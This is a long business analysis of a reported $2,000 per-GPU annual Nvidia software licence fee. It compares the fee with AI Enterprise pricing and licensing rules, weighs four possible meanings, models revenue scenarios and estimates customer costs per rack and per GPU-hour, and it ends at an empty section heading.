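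Management tools are harder to assess. OpenShell's open-source gateway already manages large numbers of sandboxes, so a paid tool would have to do more. Nvidia is developing Nvidia Kubernetes Engine, which manages clusters of machines with GPUs. Barkley announced it on the same day as the OpenShell donation, but nothing so far connects it with the $2,000 fee.

Red Hat has long sold subscriptions for open-source software, chiefly its version of the Linux operating system, so the business model is well established. But Nvidia would have to compete with companies like Red Hat and with customers' own engineers to support OpenShell and Dynamo, which could limit what it can charge. Red Hat has described how customers can deploy OpenShell on Red Hat's AI platform, and it could support the software there without Nvidia's permission. Nvidia would not face this competition in licensing NIM, or Sentry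 if that turns out to need a licence, because nobody else may sell them without its agreement.

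## The existing licence and how the $2,000 figure could fit it

Nvidia already sells a package of this kind, AI Enterprise, which is the obvious comparison for Huang's figure. The price list and licence terms described here predate the Berlin conference, so they cannot include any fee Nvidia devised later. They do show how Nvidia counted GPUs and when it already charged much less than $4,500.

### What AI Enterprise contains

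According to Nvidia's *Overview*, four parts of the suite are available only to paying customers: NIM, release branches (the stable versions with security fixes), vGPU for Compute (which lets several virtual machines share a GPU), and technical support with agreed response times. The suite also includes Omniverse, a set of tools for simulating factories and other physical places in 3D, and Run:ai, which schedules jobs on a shared pool of GPUs.

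Customers choose between newer software and software that stays the same for longer. Nvidia supports a production branch for nine months and some long-term branches for up to three years. A hospital that has to retest its systems after every change might want a long-term branch, while a startup would probably prefer the newest features.

Every subscription includes standard support. Customers can report a problem at any hour and should get a first response within four hours, but Nvidia's engineers are available only on working days, from 8 am to 5 pm local time. If the accounts department's agent broke down on a Friday evening, the company might not get much help until Monday. Round-the-clock support costs extra.

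Nvidia can change what AI Enterprise contains without creating a new product. Nvidia (2026) defined the suite in its April 2026 product terms as the software in an online catalog "as updated from time to time," and named NIM, NeMo, Omniverse and Run:ai as examples. The suite has grown before. Nvidia (2024) added Omniverse to its licensing guide in October 2024, and the suite now includes Run:ai, which still had its own part numbers in Lenovo Press's *NVIDIA Software Product Guide* in January 2026. Nvidia could add a supported version of OpenShell in the same way, and existing subscribers would get it without buying another licence.

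AI Enterprise came closer than anything else Nvidia was known to sell in October to Huang's phrase "all the software that Nvidia provides that runs agents." It includes software for serving models and sharing GPUs, with support for both. But it also includes tools for training models and simulating factories, which the accounts agent would never use.

### When a company needs a licence

According to Nvidia's licensing guide, a company needs a licence for every GPU in any server or workstation that hosts any part of the suite. The number of licences therefore depends on how the company spreads its work across servers or workstations. Suppose each server has eight GPUs and the company needs 200 GPUs for agents. If the agents fill 25 servers, it needs 200 licences, which cost $900,000 a year at the list price. If they use two GPUs in each of 100 servers, it needs 800 licences, which cost $3.6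 million a year.

If Huang's fee followed this rule, a company could save a lot of money by keeping its agents on as few servers as possible.

A server without any GPUs needs one licence, however many CPUs it has. OpenShell runs agents on CPUs, so if Nvidia added it to the suite, a company using the supported version would need licences for its CPU servers as well.

Besides allowing free testing, Nvidia lets owners of PCs and workstations with RTX GPUs run certain NIM packages without a paid licence, as long as the machine does not serve several users.

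Other customers have already paid for the licence as part of the hardware. Nvidia includes five years of AI Enterprise with the H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL, which are from the Hopper generation before Blackwell, and three years with the A800 40GB Active, a workstation card. The subscription starts 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server maker, even if the customer has not installed it. The customer cannot move the software to another server.

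Nvidia includes AI Enterprise with its Hopper DGX systems but charges separately for it with Blackwell DGX systems. Licensing could therefore become a major part of the business, as Huang forecast, partly because customers start paying separately for software that used to come with the machine.

### Prices and published discounts

Nvidia's *Pricing* gave these list prices per GPU in June 2026. All of them include standard support.

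| Term | Standard price | Standard price per year | Education and startup price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $4,500 | $4,500 | $1,125 |
| 3 years | $13,500 | $4,500 | $3,375 |
| 5 years | $18,000 | $3,600 | $4,500 |
| No end date, with 5 years of support | $22,500 | Depends on years of use | $5,625 |

Customers get no discount for committing to three years and 20% off for committing to five. Schools, research institutions and members of Nvidia's programs for startups and software developers can pay 75% less, but Nvidia limits how many licences program members can buy at that price. A startup, for example, can buy up to 64 one-year subscriptions in 12 months.

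In the cloud, customers can pay $1 per GPU per hour, or $8,760 for a GPU that runs all year. The one-year subscription is therefore cheaper for anyone who needs the software for more than 4,500 hours, about half the year. According to the marketplace listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hourly customers get up to three support requests, while customers with privately negotiated prices get unlimited support.

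Nvidia does not publish a discount for large orders. It offers cloud customers custom quotes for commitments of one to three years, and big buyers of its other licences can presumably negotiate too. Small buyers pay close to the list price or more. The retailer CDW offers one year for $4,764.99 on its page *NVIDIA AI Enterprise Essentials*. A page by the reseller SHI, also titled *NVIDIA AI Enterprise Essentials*, shows a one-year list price of $5,252 from the server maker HPE.

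The largest documented discount for ordinary businesses depends on the hardware. The April terms let Nvidia charge different prices for subscriptions tied to "designated platforms," such as the RTX PRO Server. A customer who uses one of these subscriptions on another machine may have to pay the difference between its price and the full price.

Nvidia offers a software kit for the RTX PRO 6000, a GPU used in these servers. HPE's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Software QuickSpecs* lists one licence for AI Enterprise, one for Omniverse and 48 for virtual desktops and workstations in the kit. HPE sells the kit only with that GPU. SHI's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* gives the kit's five-year list price as $10,507, or about $2,101 a year, which is close to Huang's figure of $2,000.

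LambdaTek, another reseller, lists three years of the kit at $7,857.64, or about $2,619 a year, on its page *HPE NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition per GPU 3-year E-LTU*. It charges $15,816.47 for three years of AI Enterprise alone. A customer with the right GPU can therefore buy the suite and the virtual desktop licences for about half the usual price of the suite.

Nvidia's price list omits the kit, but Nvidia probably charges less for it than HPE does. HPE's one-year price for AI Enterprise is about 17% above Nvidia's. If HPE adds the same percentage to the kit, Nvidia's five-year price would be about $9,000, half of what it charges for AI Enterprise. At half price, the kit would cost $1,800 a year on a five-year licence or $2,250 a year on a three-year one. A speaker could fairly call either price "about $2,000".

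### What counts as a GPU

A licence per GPU must also define a GPU. In several of Nvidia's recent data center products, the package that a customer buys, called a module, contains two GPU dies (single pieces of silicon) that work together.

In 2025, Huang said that Nvidia would start counting each die as a GPU. The Register pointed out that this could double the number of AI Enterprise licences some servers need, and TechSpot recalled that point after the Berlin remark. A server with eight two-die modules would need eight licences if Nvidia counted modules and 16 if it counted dies. At the list price, those would cost $36,000 and $72,000 a year. Nvidia went back to counting modules for Vera Rubin, at least when it describes its systems.

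The licensing guide does not settle which count applies. Nvidia requires a separate licence for each GPU on a card that holds more than one, but the guide mentions neither dies nor modules. An older card like the A16 has four GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, so it needs four licences. A module with two dies could need one licence or two, depending on whether Nvidia calls it one GPU or two.

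Nvidia could therefore double a customer's bill without changing the wording of the rule. It counts modules in the Vera Rubin product name, which suggests that it does not intend to, but the name does not bind it contractually. A cautious buyer would ask for the number of licences in writing before ordering.

The uncertainty over counting also affects what Huang's figure means. If a customer needs one AI Enterprise licence per two-die module, the standard price of $4,500 a year works out to $2,250 per die, and the five-year price to $1,800 per die a year. Huang could have reached "about $2,000" by dividing the existing price this way. But that would mean counting each die as a GPU, a method Nvidia had just dropped for its newest systems, and he gave no sign of doing so.

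### A lower price for the same suite

The $2,000 per GPU per year could be what some customers already pay for AI Enterprise. Their total would then be 56% below the one-year list price and 44% below the yearly cost of a five-year subscription.

Huang's description fits a discounted AI Enterprise licence well. AI Enterprise is the broadest suite that Nvidia licenses per GPU per year. Huang spoke in the present tense and Nvidia later said nothing more about the fee, which is consistent with a price already in use. A buyer ordering tens of thousands of licences could expect a discount of this size.

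Through the RTX PRO kit, Nvidia already accepts about half its standard price from ordinary companies, on orders as small as one GPU. Without that example, this explanation would rest mostly on guesses about private contracts. TechSpot and Sozinov compared Huang's figure only with the standard prices, which makes it look stranger than it is.

The kit is an imperfect match because it works with only one type of GPU, while Huang was speaking about AI factories the day after promoting Vera Rubin. Nvidia does market RTX PRO servers to companies that want small AI factories, but most people would take "AI factory" to mean something bigger. Nvidia could extend the same discount to Vera Rubin without rewriting the April terms, which give the RTX PRO Server only as an example of a designated platform.

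It would also be odd for a chief executive to mention a discount in public, since customers paying $4,500 could ask for the lower price. Huang may not have thought of this while answering a question on stage.

### A narrower product for agents

Nvidia could instead charge $2,000 per GPU per year for a product that only runs and supervises agents, without the tools for training and simulation. Customers who also wanted AI Enterprise would pay for both.

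The price is plausible for a smaller product, and Huang specified software "that runs agents" a day after Nvidia presented its architecture for agents. Nvidia has sold some software separately from the suite, so a separate licence for agent software would not be unusual. In January, for example, Lenovo listed separate subscriptions to Run:ai for servers with the RTX PRO 6000.

The phrase "all the software" is hard to reconcile with a narrow product. Such a product would have to include NIM to cover all the software that runs agents, but a company that serves its own model with NIM in production already needs AI Enterprise. The product would therefore duplicate the part of AI Enterprise that many customers care about most.

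Nvidia has also been giving away software that such a product would contain. It has donated OpenShell and, as Barkley announced in November, is contributing to Agent Substrate, an open-source project led by Google for operating large numbers of long-running agents. Nvidia could still charge for Sentry and support, but $2,000 is a lot for those two, since it is 44% of the price of the whole suite.

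### An addition to AI Enterprise

If the fee were added to the price of AI Enterprise, a customer would pay $6,500 per GPU per year with a one-year subscription, or $5,600 with a five-year one. Some owners of Hopper cards would pay only the $2,000 until the subscription included with their card expired.

Nvidia has sold additions to the suite before. In 2024, it charged $1,250 a year for the edition of AI Enterprise that runs on IGX, its computers for industrial and medical equipment. Customers could add a safety extension for $750 a year (60% of the basic subscription) or tools for building a custom operating system for $500 (40%). Huang's $2,000 would be 44% of the one-year price for the standard edition, so an addition at that price would be in line with these two.

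An added fee could also make sense commercially. A customer who already relies on AI Enterprise to serve models might pay more for monitoring and quarantine once its agents can move money. Nvidia would keep its income from the suite and earn more from each GPU.

Huang's wording makes this explanation unlikely. He said that $2,000 would pay "to run all the software," but if the fee were an add-on, the customer would need to spend another $3,600 or $4,500 first. Someone describing an add-on would normally mention the product it adds to, even in a short answer. Huang might have left it out for simplicity, but then he would have understated the price of running agents by nearly two-thirds.

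### A replacement for AI Enterprise

Nvidia could also replace the suite with a cheaper one designed for agents. The total would be $2,000 per GPU per year, the same as with a discount, but every customer would get the new price and the suite's contents would probably change.

A replacement would fit the phrase "the way that we license will be" most fully, since it would change how Nvidia licenses its software in general. It would also explain "all the software." Nvidia made a smaller change of this kind in April, when it brought its separate Omniverse subscriptions under the AI Enterprise name. It let existing subscriptions run until they ended and moved new purchases and renewals to new part numbers. It could handle a new agent suite in the same way.

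Nvidia would need good reasons to cut the price that much. At $2,000, it would have to sell 2.25 times as many licences to earn what it earns from one-year subscriptions at $4,500. That could happen if agents spread quickly, or if the lower price persuaded companies to license every GPU they own. But Nvidia can already offer discounts only to customers who would not otherwise buy.

A sudden replacement would also annoy customers with long contracts. A company that paid $18,000 per GPU in September 2026 for a five-year licence would have spent $8,000 more than one that waited for the new price. Nvidia could offer these customers credits, but it would have to plan them, and a company planning such a change would not normally reveal it in an unfinished sentence.

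### The most likely explanation

A lower price for the existing suite is the most likely of the four explanations. It fits Huang's wording without requiring an unannounced product, and the RTX PRO kit is the only documented offer that includes AI Enterprise for around $2,000 a year on ordinary business terms. Huang may have meant the kit itself, a similar price for larger systems, or a typical negotiated price.

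The closeness of the numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia has so many prices that some will come near $2,000 by chance. For example, the IGX edition and its safety extension together cost exactly $2,000 a year, and a cloud customer who uses one GPU for 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, also pays exactly $2,000. Huang was almost certainly not thinking of either. The kit deserves more weight because it contains the suite and Nvidia sells it by the GPU for terms of several years, but its price could still be near $2,000 by coincidence.

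Huang could also have been speaking loosely, giving a round number or a price he half remembered from an internal meeting. In that case none of the four explanations is quite right, and looking for the exact product is a mistake. This is plausible enough to make the case for a discount only moderately strong.

The next most likely explanation is that the fee covers a narrower product, which Nvidia could still build around Sentry and support. The fee could also be added to the existing licence or replace it, but Huang would then have left out something important, either most of the price or the end of an existing product.

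A new price list could settle much of how the $2,000 fee relates to the existing licence. Nvidia gives each licence a part number; Lenovo lists AI Enterprise subscriptions under 731-AI7003 and the RTX PRO 6000 kit under 731-AI7027. A new number for agent software at about $2,000 would point to a separate product, and the ordering notes would show whether it was an add-on to AI Enterprise. HPE already states in its notes that customers can buy round-the-clock support only with an existing AI Enterprise subscription. If Nvidia withdrew 731-AI7003 and offered customers a $2,000 suite at renewal, the suite would replace the existing licence.

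A negotiated discount would be harder to confirm, because it would appear on customers' order forms and not on a public price list. The best place to find one may be a contract with a university or government agency that has to publish what it pays. To be useful, the contract would need to specify the software, GPU type and subscription length, since a $2,000 price for the RTX PRO kit would be little evidence of what Nvidia charges for Vera Rubin.

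## What the fee could bring Nvidia, set against its accounts

Nvidia already saw a large market for software before Huang forecast that licensing would become a major part of the business. At an investor day in March 2022, it estimated the long-term market for its enterprise software at $300 billion, split equally between AI Enterprise and Omniverse, and the market for its chips and systems at the same amount. These estimates describe what customers might one day spend, not what Nvidia expects to sell, but Nvidia evidently thought software could matter as much as hardware. It now sells data center hardware at a rate of more than $400 billion a year. The last software figure it appears to have published was an annual rate of $1.5 billion, in November 2024.

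### Five attempts at recurring revenue

Nvidia's oldest licence of this kind is for virtual GPU software, which lets several people share one GPU in a data center. An engineering firm can use it to run design programs on a central server and send the picture to employees' ordinary laptops. Nvidia included the sharing feature with its first cards for this purpose, but in 2015, with a version called GRID 2.0, it began to charge for the software separately, at a price per simultaneous user. Enough customers paid that Nvidia still sells these licences, including the 48 in the RTX PRO kit.

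AI Enterprise followed in August 2021, at first for companies that ran their servers on VMware's software. Subscriptions started at $2,000 a year per CPU socket, the same number Huang gave in Berlin but for a different unit. By March 2024 Nvidia was charging $4,500 a year per GPU. At list prices, a server with two CPUs and eight GPUs would have cost $4,000 a year to license in 2021 and $36,000 in 2024. The suite had grown by then, but the change of unit, which turned two licences into eight, raised the bill more than the higher price did. Huang could have partly remembered the 2021 price, though it would be odd to quote it five years later.

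Nvidia began selling Omniverse Enterprise in November 2021, from $9,000 a year. BMW used Omniverse to plan factories in simulation before building them. Nvidia does not seem to have published any revenue figure for the product. It moved Omniverse under the AI Enterprise name in April 2026.

Nvidia launched DGX Cloud, a rental service, in March 2023. Customers paid at least $36,999 a month for eight GPUs with Nvidia's software installed, or about $55,500 per GPU per year. Most of that covered hardware and electricity. Nvidia rented the machines from cloud companies such as Oracle, so it competed for customers with some of the largest buyers of its chips. The Information reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had pulled back from selling the service to other businesses and was using much of the capacity for its own research.

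In April 2024, Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company that made scheduling software of the same name. It completed the purchase that December, for about $700 million according to press reports. Nvidia then released the product's core scheduler as open source and put the commercial version into AI Enterprise.

Nvidia has folded Omniverse, Run:ai and the compute version of its virtual GPU software into its AI Enterprise suite. A separate licence for agent software would depart from this practice. If Nvidia did launch one, it might well add the software to the suite within a few years.

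### The software revenue Nvidia has disclosed

Nvidia's accounts don't list software revenue separately. The known figures come from Colette Kress, who gave them to analysts on results calls. Most are annualized, meaning that Nvidia calculated a full year's revenue at its current rate.

| Date | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year | "Software business" |
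| November 2023 | On course for $1 billion, annualized, by January 2024 | Recurring software, support and services |
| February 2024 | $1 billion, annualized | Software and services |
| August 2024 | Expected to approach $2 billion, annualized, by January 2025 | Software, software as a service, and support |
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion, annualized; more than $2 billion expected by January 2025 | Software, service and support |

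These categories cover more than software licences. "Services" may include DGX Cloud, and "support" may include help with hardware. Some of the money probably also came from customers who never chose to buy software. Kress said in August 2023 that Nvidia was including AI Enterprise with DGX systems and some H100 cards, and accounting rules generally require a company that sells a bundle to assign part of the price to each item.

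Software revenue grew fast in this period, but no faster than revenue from chips. The $1 billion rate was about 1.1% of Nvidia's annualized revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2024, and the $1.5 billion rate three quarters later was also about 1.1%.

Nvidia does not appear to have said whether it reached $2 billion, or to have given a comparable figure since. It may have missed the target, or it may have reached it and decided that $2 billion was no longer large enough to mention on a call about far larger sums.

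Even if the whole $2 billion target had come from AI Enterprise at $4,500 a licence, Nvidia would have had only about 444,000 paid licences, far fewer than the five million used as the starting point for projections that circulated in October 2026. Discounts would make the true number higher, while the services and support included in the total would make it lower.

Deferred revenue, the money customers have paid for things Nvidia has not yet supplied, is a possible indirect measure because it would include a three-year subscription paid in advance. But Nvidia combines software support with hardware support, cloud services and other licences in this item, so outsiders cannot tell how much comes from AI Enterprise.

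### The November results

Press reports in October compared the fee with quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, the latest figure at the time. On 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, three days after Huang's remark. Analysts had expected $109 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Nvidia's revenue for those two quarters was nearly as much as the $215.9 billion it took in during the whole of the previous fiscal year, which ended in January 2026 (Constellation Research, *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand*).

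secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion from hyperscale companies, which operate the largest data centers, $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, and $8.2 billion from edge computing, meaning machines outside data centers. These amounts add up to the full $115.8 billion, so they include any licence revenue. Most of that is presumably in the group of smaller clouds and other businesses, where revenue nearly tripled in a year. Those customers are buying far more from Nvidia, but the figures don't show whether they are buying software.

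Neither Nvidia's headline figures nor Kress's published statement included a number for software. More detail should come in Nvidia's 10-Q, the full quarterly report that American listed companies must file with the securities regulator. Nvidia normally files it on the day it announces its results, but this time it published a supplement and promised the report "in the coming weeks", as footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) noted. It then missed the deadline and, in a notice on 4 December, blamed material weaknesses in its internal controls, which are serious gaps in the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026), Nvidia knew of no misstatement in its earlier accounts and expected to file within a five-day extension. Combs (2026), in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*, reported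 that Huang's testimony to Congress also contributed to the delay.

Nvidia's board is reviewing undisclosed links between senior executives and former executives at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Nothing published so far connects that review with software. The November figures are unaudited, but the comparisons below would hold even if Nvidia had to correct its revenue by several billion dollars. The late report may add little about licences, because Nvidia's earlier reports did not list software separately.

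### The projections of licence revenue

TechSpot calculated that every million licensed GPUs would bring in $2 billion a year. Tom's Hardware used a larger scenario from the business site FourWeekMBA, in which five million licences bring in $10 billion a year, or $50 billion over five years. Sozinov repeated these sums and added that the five-year total depends on customers renewing.

Even if every customer renewed, Nvidia would reach the $50 billion total only if it sold all five million licences at the start of the first year and every customer paid the full $2,000. Customers would also have to license another GPU for each licensed one they retired. Companies rarely sell a new product this way, and AI Enterprise had probably reached well under a million paid licences after more than three years on sale.

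The scenarios in the table change one or two of these assumptions at a time. With 80% renewal, a fifth of the existing licences lapse each year, and Nvidia replaces them only through any new sales the scenario includes.

| Scenario | First year | Fifth year | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five million licences at the start, all renewed | $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Five million at the start, 80% renewed each year | $10 billion | $4.1 billion | $33.6 billion |
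| One million new licences each year, all renewed | $2 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| One million new licences each year, 80% renewed | $2 billion | $6.7 billion | $23.1 billion |
| The same, with an average discount of 25% | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | $17.3 billion |

A gradual start lowers the five-year total more than imperfect renewal does. But if Nvidia adds a million licences a year and keeps them all, its annual licence revenue is still rising by $2 billion a year when the five years end. If it starts with five million and loses a fifth each year, its annual revenue has fallen by more than half by then and is still dropping.

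Even in the last row, Nvidia would have about 3.4 million paid licences in the fifth year. That is several times as many as its software revenue implied in early 2025, so the case is not pessimistic.

None of these totals accounts for what customers already pay. If the $2,000 is a discounted price for AI Enterprise, the most likely explanation, Nvidia's accounts already include part of the projected revenue. If Nvidia instead replaced the suite with a cheaper one, it would lose $2,500 a year on each licence that moved from $4,500 to $2,000. If it had $2 billion a year in full-price subscriptions and all of those customers moved, it would lose about $1.1 billion a year and would need to sell about 556,000 new licences to make that up.

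The scenarios are useful mainly for showing which facts are missing. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many licences it has sold, how many customers renew, or what the average customer pays. Any projection will be Huang's number multiplied by a guess until Nvidia publishes at least one of these figures.

### The fee compared with total revenue

Even in the most generous scenario, five million licences would bring in $10 billion a year, which is small for a company of Nvidia's size. That was 2.6% of annualized revenue when quarterly revenue was $96.2 billion, and it is 2.2% now that quarterly revenue is $115.8 billion, or $463 billion a year. Between those two consecutive quarters, Nvidia's revenue rose by $19.6 billion, almost twice what the licences would bring in over a year.

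Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter, give or take 3%. That margin is $3.9 billion in either direction, while five million licences would bring in $2.5 billion a quarter. Nvidia could gain or lose the entire income from the fee without missing its forecast. (Multiplying the $130 billion by four would exaggerate its yearly revenue, because the current quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13.)

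Huang did not say what share of revenue he would call "major." A tenth seems a modest threshold, and at the November rate, reaching it would take about 23 million licences at $2,000 each. If the licence revenue were added to Nvidia's existing sales, it would take nearly 26 million, because total revenue would also grow.

There may not be that many suitable GPUs in use. In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia expected to ship 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026. He appeared to be counting dies, which would mean about ten million modules. A licence for every module would bring in $20 billion a year. Licensing every die instead would bring in $40 billion, still less than a tenth of Nvidia's current revenue. Actual shipments have probably been higher, because Nvidia has grown faster than it expected then, and older Hopper GPUs can run agents too. But both estimates assume that every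 customer pays, so actual income could be lower.

Many GPUs will not be licensed, because the largest cloud and internet companies buy more than half of Nvidia's data center hardware and can write much of their own software. If other buyers own about 44% of the Blackwell and Rubin modules, in line with their share of data center revenue last quarter, they have around 4.4 million. To reach five million licences, Nvidia would have to sell one for each of those modules and about 600,000 more. It could sell some of the extra licences to businesses that rent GPUs from Amazon or Google and license the software themselves. It could also reach five million more easily if it counted each die in a module as a separate GPU.

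The threshold is also rising. Kress expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year that starts in February 2027, which would take it above $700 billion. To earn a tenth of that from licences at $2,000 each, Nvidia would have to sell more than 35 million. For licensing to become a major part of the business by this standard, Nvidia would have to charge much more, find new kinds of customers, or see its chip sales fall.

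### The case for charging

The usual argument for selling software, its high profit margin, is weaker for Nvidia because the company's margin is already high. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8% last quarter, closer to a software company's than to a typical manufacturer's. If Nvidia kept 90 cents of every licence dollar, five million licences, worth $10 billion a year, would raise its overall margin to about 75.1%. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, and the licences would offset only about a tenth of that decline.

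The income would be larger relative to Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and engineers' salaries. These were $9.2 billion last quarter, or about $37 billion a year, so licence revenue of $10 billion could cover more than a quarter of them.

TechSpot gave a better reason for the fee, which is that the money would not depend on anyone buying new chips. Nvidia has had sharp downturns before, including a 27% fall in gaming revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, when demand dropped after the pandemic and shops had too many cards in stock.

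Licence income would not protect Nvidia from a serious downturn, however. If sales halved, Nvidia would lose about $232 billion a year in revenue, and $10 billion of licences would replace about 4% of that. If customers stopped buying, it would also have to honor or renegotiate its supply commitments, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Licence income would help to keep the engineers employed, but it would cover little of those commitments.

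The fee looks more significant for a single GPU than for Nvidia as a whole. Huang valued the orders in his forecast of 20 million GPUs at about $500 billion, including networking. That is roughly $50,000 per module. Five years of licences at $2,000 would add $10,000, a fifth of the revenue from the original sale. The fee is a small part of the projections because they assume that few GPUs would carry it.

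Nvidia can also sell licences for GPUs that are already installed, including those from earlier generations, so a shortage of chips would not limit these sales. Kress said on 1 December that demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeded supply.

Huang has also given a reason to think customers will pay more readily for agents than for earlier AI products. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he pointed out that nobody paid for web search and argued that people won't pay for information alone. He thinks AI is now worth paying for because it can do work, most clearly in programming. The accounts department might not pay for a chatbot that summarizes invoices but could pay for an agent that finds the overcharge. However, the company that makes the model or the accounting software may have a stronger claim to that money than Nvidia.

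### The case for giving the software away

Nvidia already earns money from its free software, which raises the price and sales volume of its chips. Huang told Stratechery that speeding up programs with GPUs was from the start a "full stack problem." Algorithms written for CPUs ran badly on GPUs, so Nvidia had to rewrite them, and it needed outside developers to use the results. By his count, 10 to 30 companies worked in parallel computing three decades ago, and only Nvidia survived. He credited its decision to focus on speeding up applications instead of trying to get rid of the CPU. Huang has an obvious interest in this account, but Nvidia's margins are hard to explain by its chip hardware alone.

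After the November results, Kerravala (2026) similarly argued in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that competitors struggle to catch up with Nvidia because of the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips. The largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. Software they already knew probably helped, and every week saved lets them earn revenue sooner and brings forward their next order from Nvidia.

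In the same interview, Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI factory at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building. That leaves at least $33 billion for computing, networking, storage and other equipment, much of which Nvidia could supply. If the factory had 400,000 GPUs, licensing all of them would bring in $800 million a year, or $4 billion over five years. If free software persuaded the owner to choose Nvidia over a competitor, the equipment order would be worth far more to Nvidia than the licences.

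Five million licences at a 90% margin would give Nvidia $9 billion of gross profit a year. At the margin in its November accounts, Nvidia makes the same profit on $12 billion of ordinary sales, about 2.6% of its revenue. It would therefore be worse off if the fee drove away more than roughly one sale in 40, or about one in 190 if it sold only one million licences.

Nvidia would probably lose very few sales by charging a fee now, because chips are scarce and another customer will take any that the first one refuses. It could lose more once supply catches up and customers can choose. A company that decides in 2027 to build its agents on free software from elsewhere may find it easier to buy a competitor's chips in 2029. Nvidia would receive the licence revenue at once, but any lost sales would come years later, when it would be hard to tell what had caused them.

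Nvidia's recent decisions mostly favor free software. It donated OpenShell three weeks after the Berlin conference, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models and other AI tools. Both could bring more developers to Nvidia's hardware, if OpenShell and Hugging Face work well on it.

Nvidia can limit the risk by continuing to charge only businesses that use its software in production. A startup choosing its first chips would then pay no fee, and a bank that already has thousands of GPUs is much less likely to change suppliers over $2,000 per GPU per year. But Nvidia already sells AI Enterprise this way, and in the last published figures, all of its software, service and support brought in only about 1% of its revenue.

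## What customers would pay, and how they and analysts responded

Nvidia can raise that share only if more customers decide its software is worth the price. A company with a single rack of 72 GPUs would probably pay less for Huang's licence than for one experienced engineer. A company with 100,000 GPUs could hire hundreds of engineers for what the licence would cost it, and have them build or maintain the software.

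### The cost per rack, cluster and hour

At Huang's figure of $2,000 per GPU, the licence for a 72-GPU rack would cost $144,000 a year. Customers would pay more for software if Nvidia charged the fee on top of a one-year AI Enterprise subscription, or charged it for each of the two dies in a module.

| | $2,000 fee alone | Fee plus AI Enterprise | Fee for each die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-GPU rack, per year | $144,000 | $468,000 | $288,000 |
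| 100,000 GPUs, per year | $200 million | $650 million | $400 million |
| Per GPU-hour at full use | $0.23 | $0.74 | $0.46 |
| Per GPU-hour at 60% use | $0.38 | $1.24 | $0.76 |

No owner keeps every GPU busy all year. In *GTC 2026 recap*, a review of Nvidia's March conference, Lockwood (2026) pointed out that Huang's estimates of what GPUs can earn assume constant use, and doubted that customers would come close to that. The row for 60% use is probably closer to what many customers would pay per hour of useful work.

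Both hourly costs are small compared with the price of renting a GPU. In January 2026, Amazon raised its price for a reserved server with eight Hopper-generation H200 GPUs to $39.80 an hour, or about $4.98 per GPU. The fee would add just under 5% to that price at full use and just under 8% at 60% use. If the accounts department rented two of these GPUs around the clock for its agents, it would pay about $87,000 a year in rent and $4,000 for the licence. Newer GPUs cost more to rent, so the fee would add a smaller percentage. In 2025, CoreWeave's list price for Blackwell GPUs in 72-GPU racks was $10.50 per GPU-hour, to which the fee would add 2% to 4%. Rental prices change quickly, and these two are some months old.

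At the rental price of $4.98 an hour, a GPU earns $2,000 in about 400 hours, or 17 days. The licence would therefore pay for itself if it prevented 17 days of downtime a year on each GPU or increased the GPU's output by about 5%. Lockwood expects reliability to matter more as customers move from training to inference, because failures during inference cut directly into profit. Good technical support could therefore be worth the money. Faster serving is a weaker reason to pay, since customers can already get much of the improvement from Dynamo and other free programs.

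Nvidia does not publish prices for its racks, but HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that a 72-GPU Blackwell rack would sell for about $3 million, or roughly $42,000 per GPU. The fee would equal almost 5% of that price each year, or 24% over five years. Lockwood expected Rubin GPUs to cost considerably more than Blackwell ones, which would make the fee a smaller share of the total.

A flat fee would be much harder on owners of cheaper GPUs. The RTX PRO 6000 cost around $8,500 when it went on sale in 2025, so five years of Huang's fee would cost $10,000, more than the card itself. HPE's list price for five years of the RTX PRO software kit is higher still, but that doesn't show how many customers would pay it.

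A year's licence for a Blackwell rack would cost about $39,000 more than the electricity to run it at full power. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, which would cost about $105,000 a year at $100 per megawatt-hour, an estimate of Microsoft's cost that Lockwood cites. Data center owners choose sites and negotiate for years to save on power, and they would presumably bargain over a software bill of this size too.

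The fee could also become more of a burden as a GPU ages. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing falls by 70% to 80% in two years. A GPU that rented for $4.98 an hour would then rent for $1.00 to $1.49, and the fee would rise from about 5% of its income to between 15% and 23%, even if it were rented all the time. Rising rents for Ampere GPUs suggest that this decline isn't certain, and a shortage can keep old chips valuable for longer than their owners expected. But owners who are unsure would have a good reason to prefer a one-year licence to a cheaper five-year one, because they could drop the licence when the GPU no longer earned enough.

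### Who would be likely to pay

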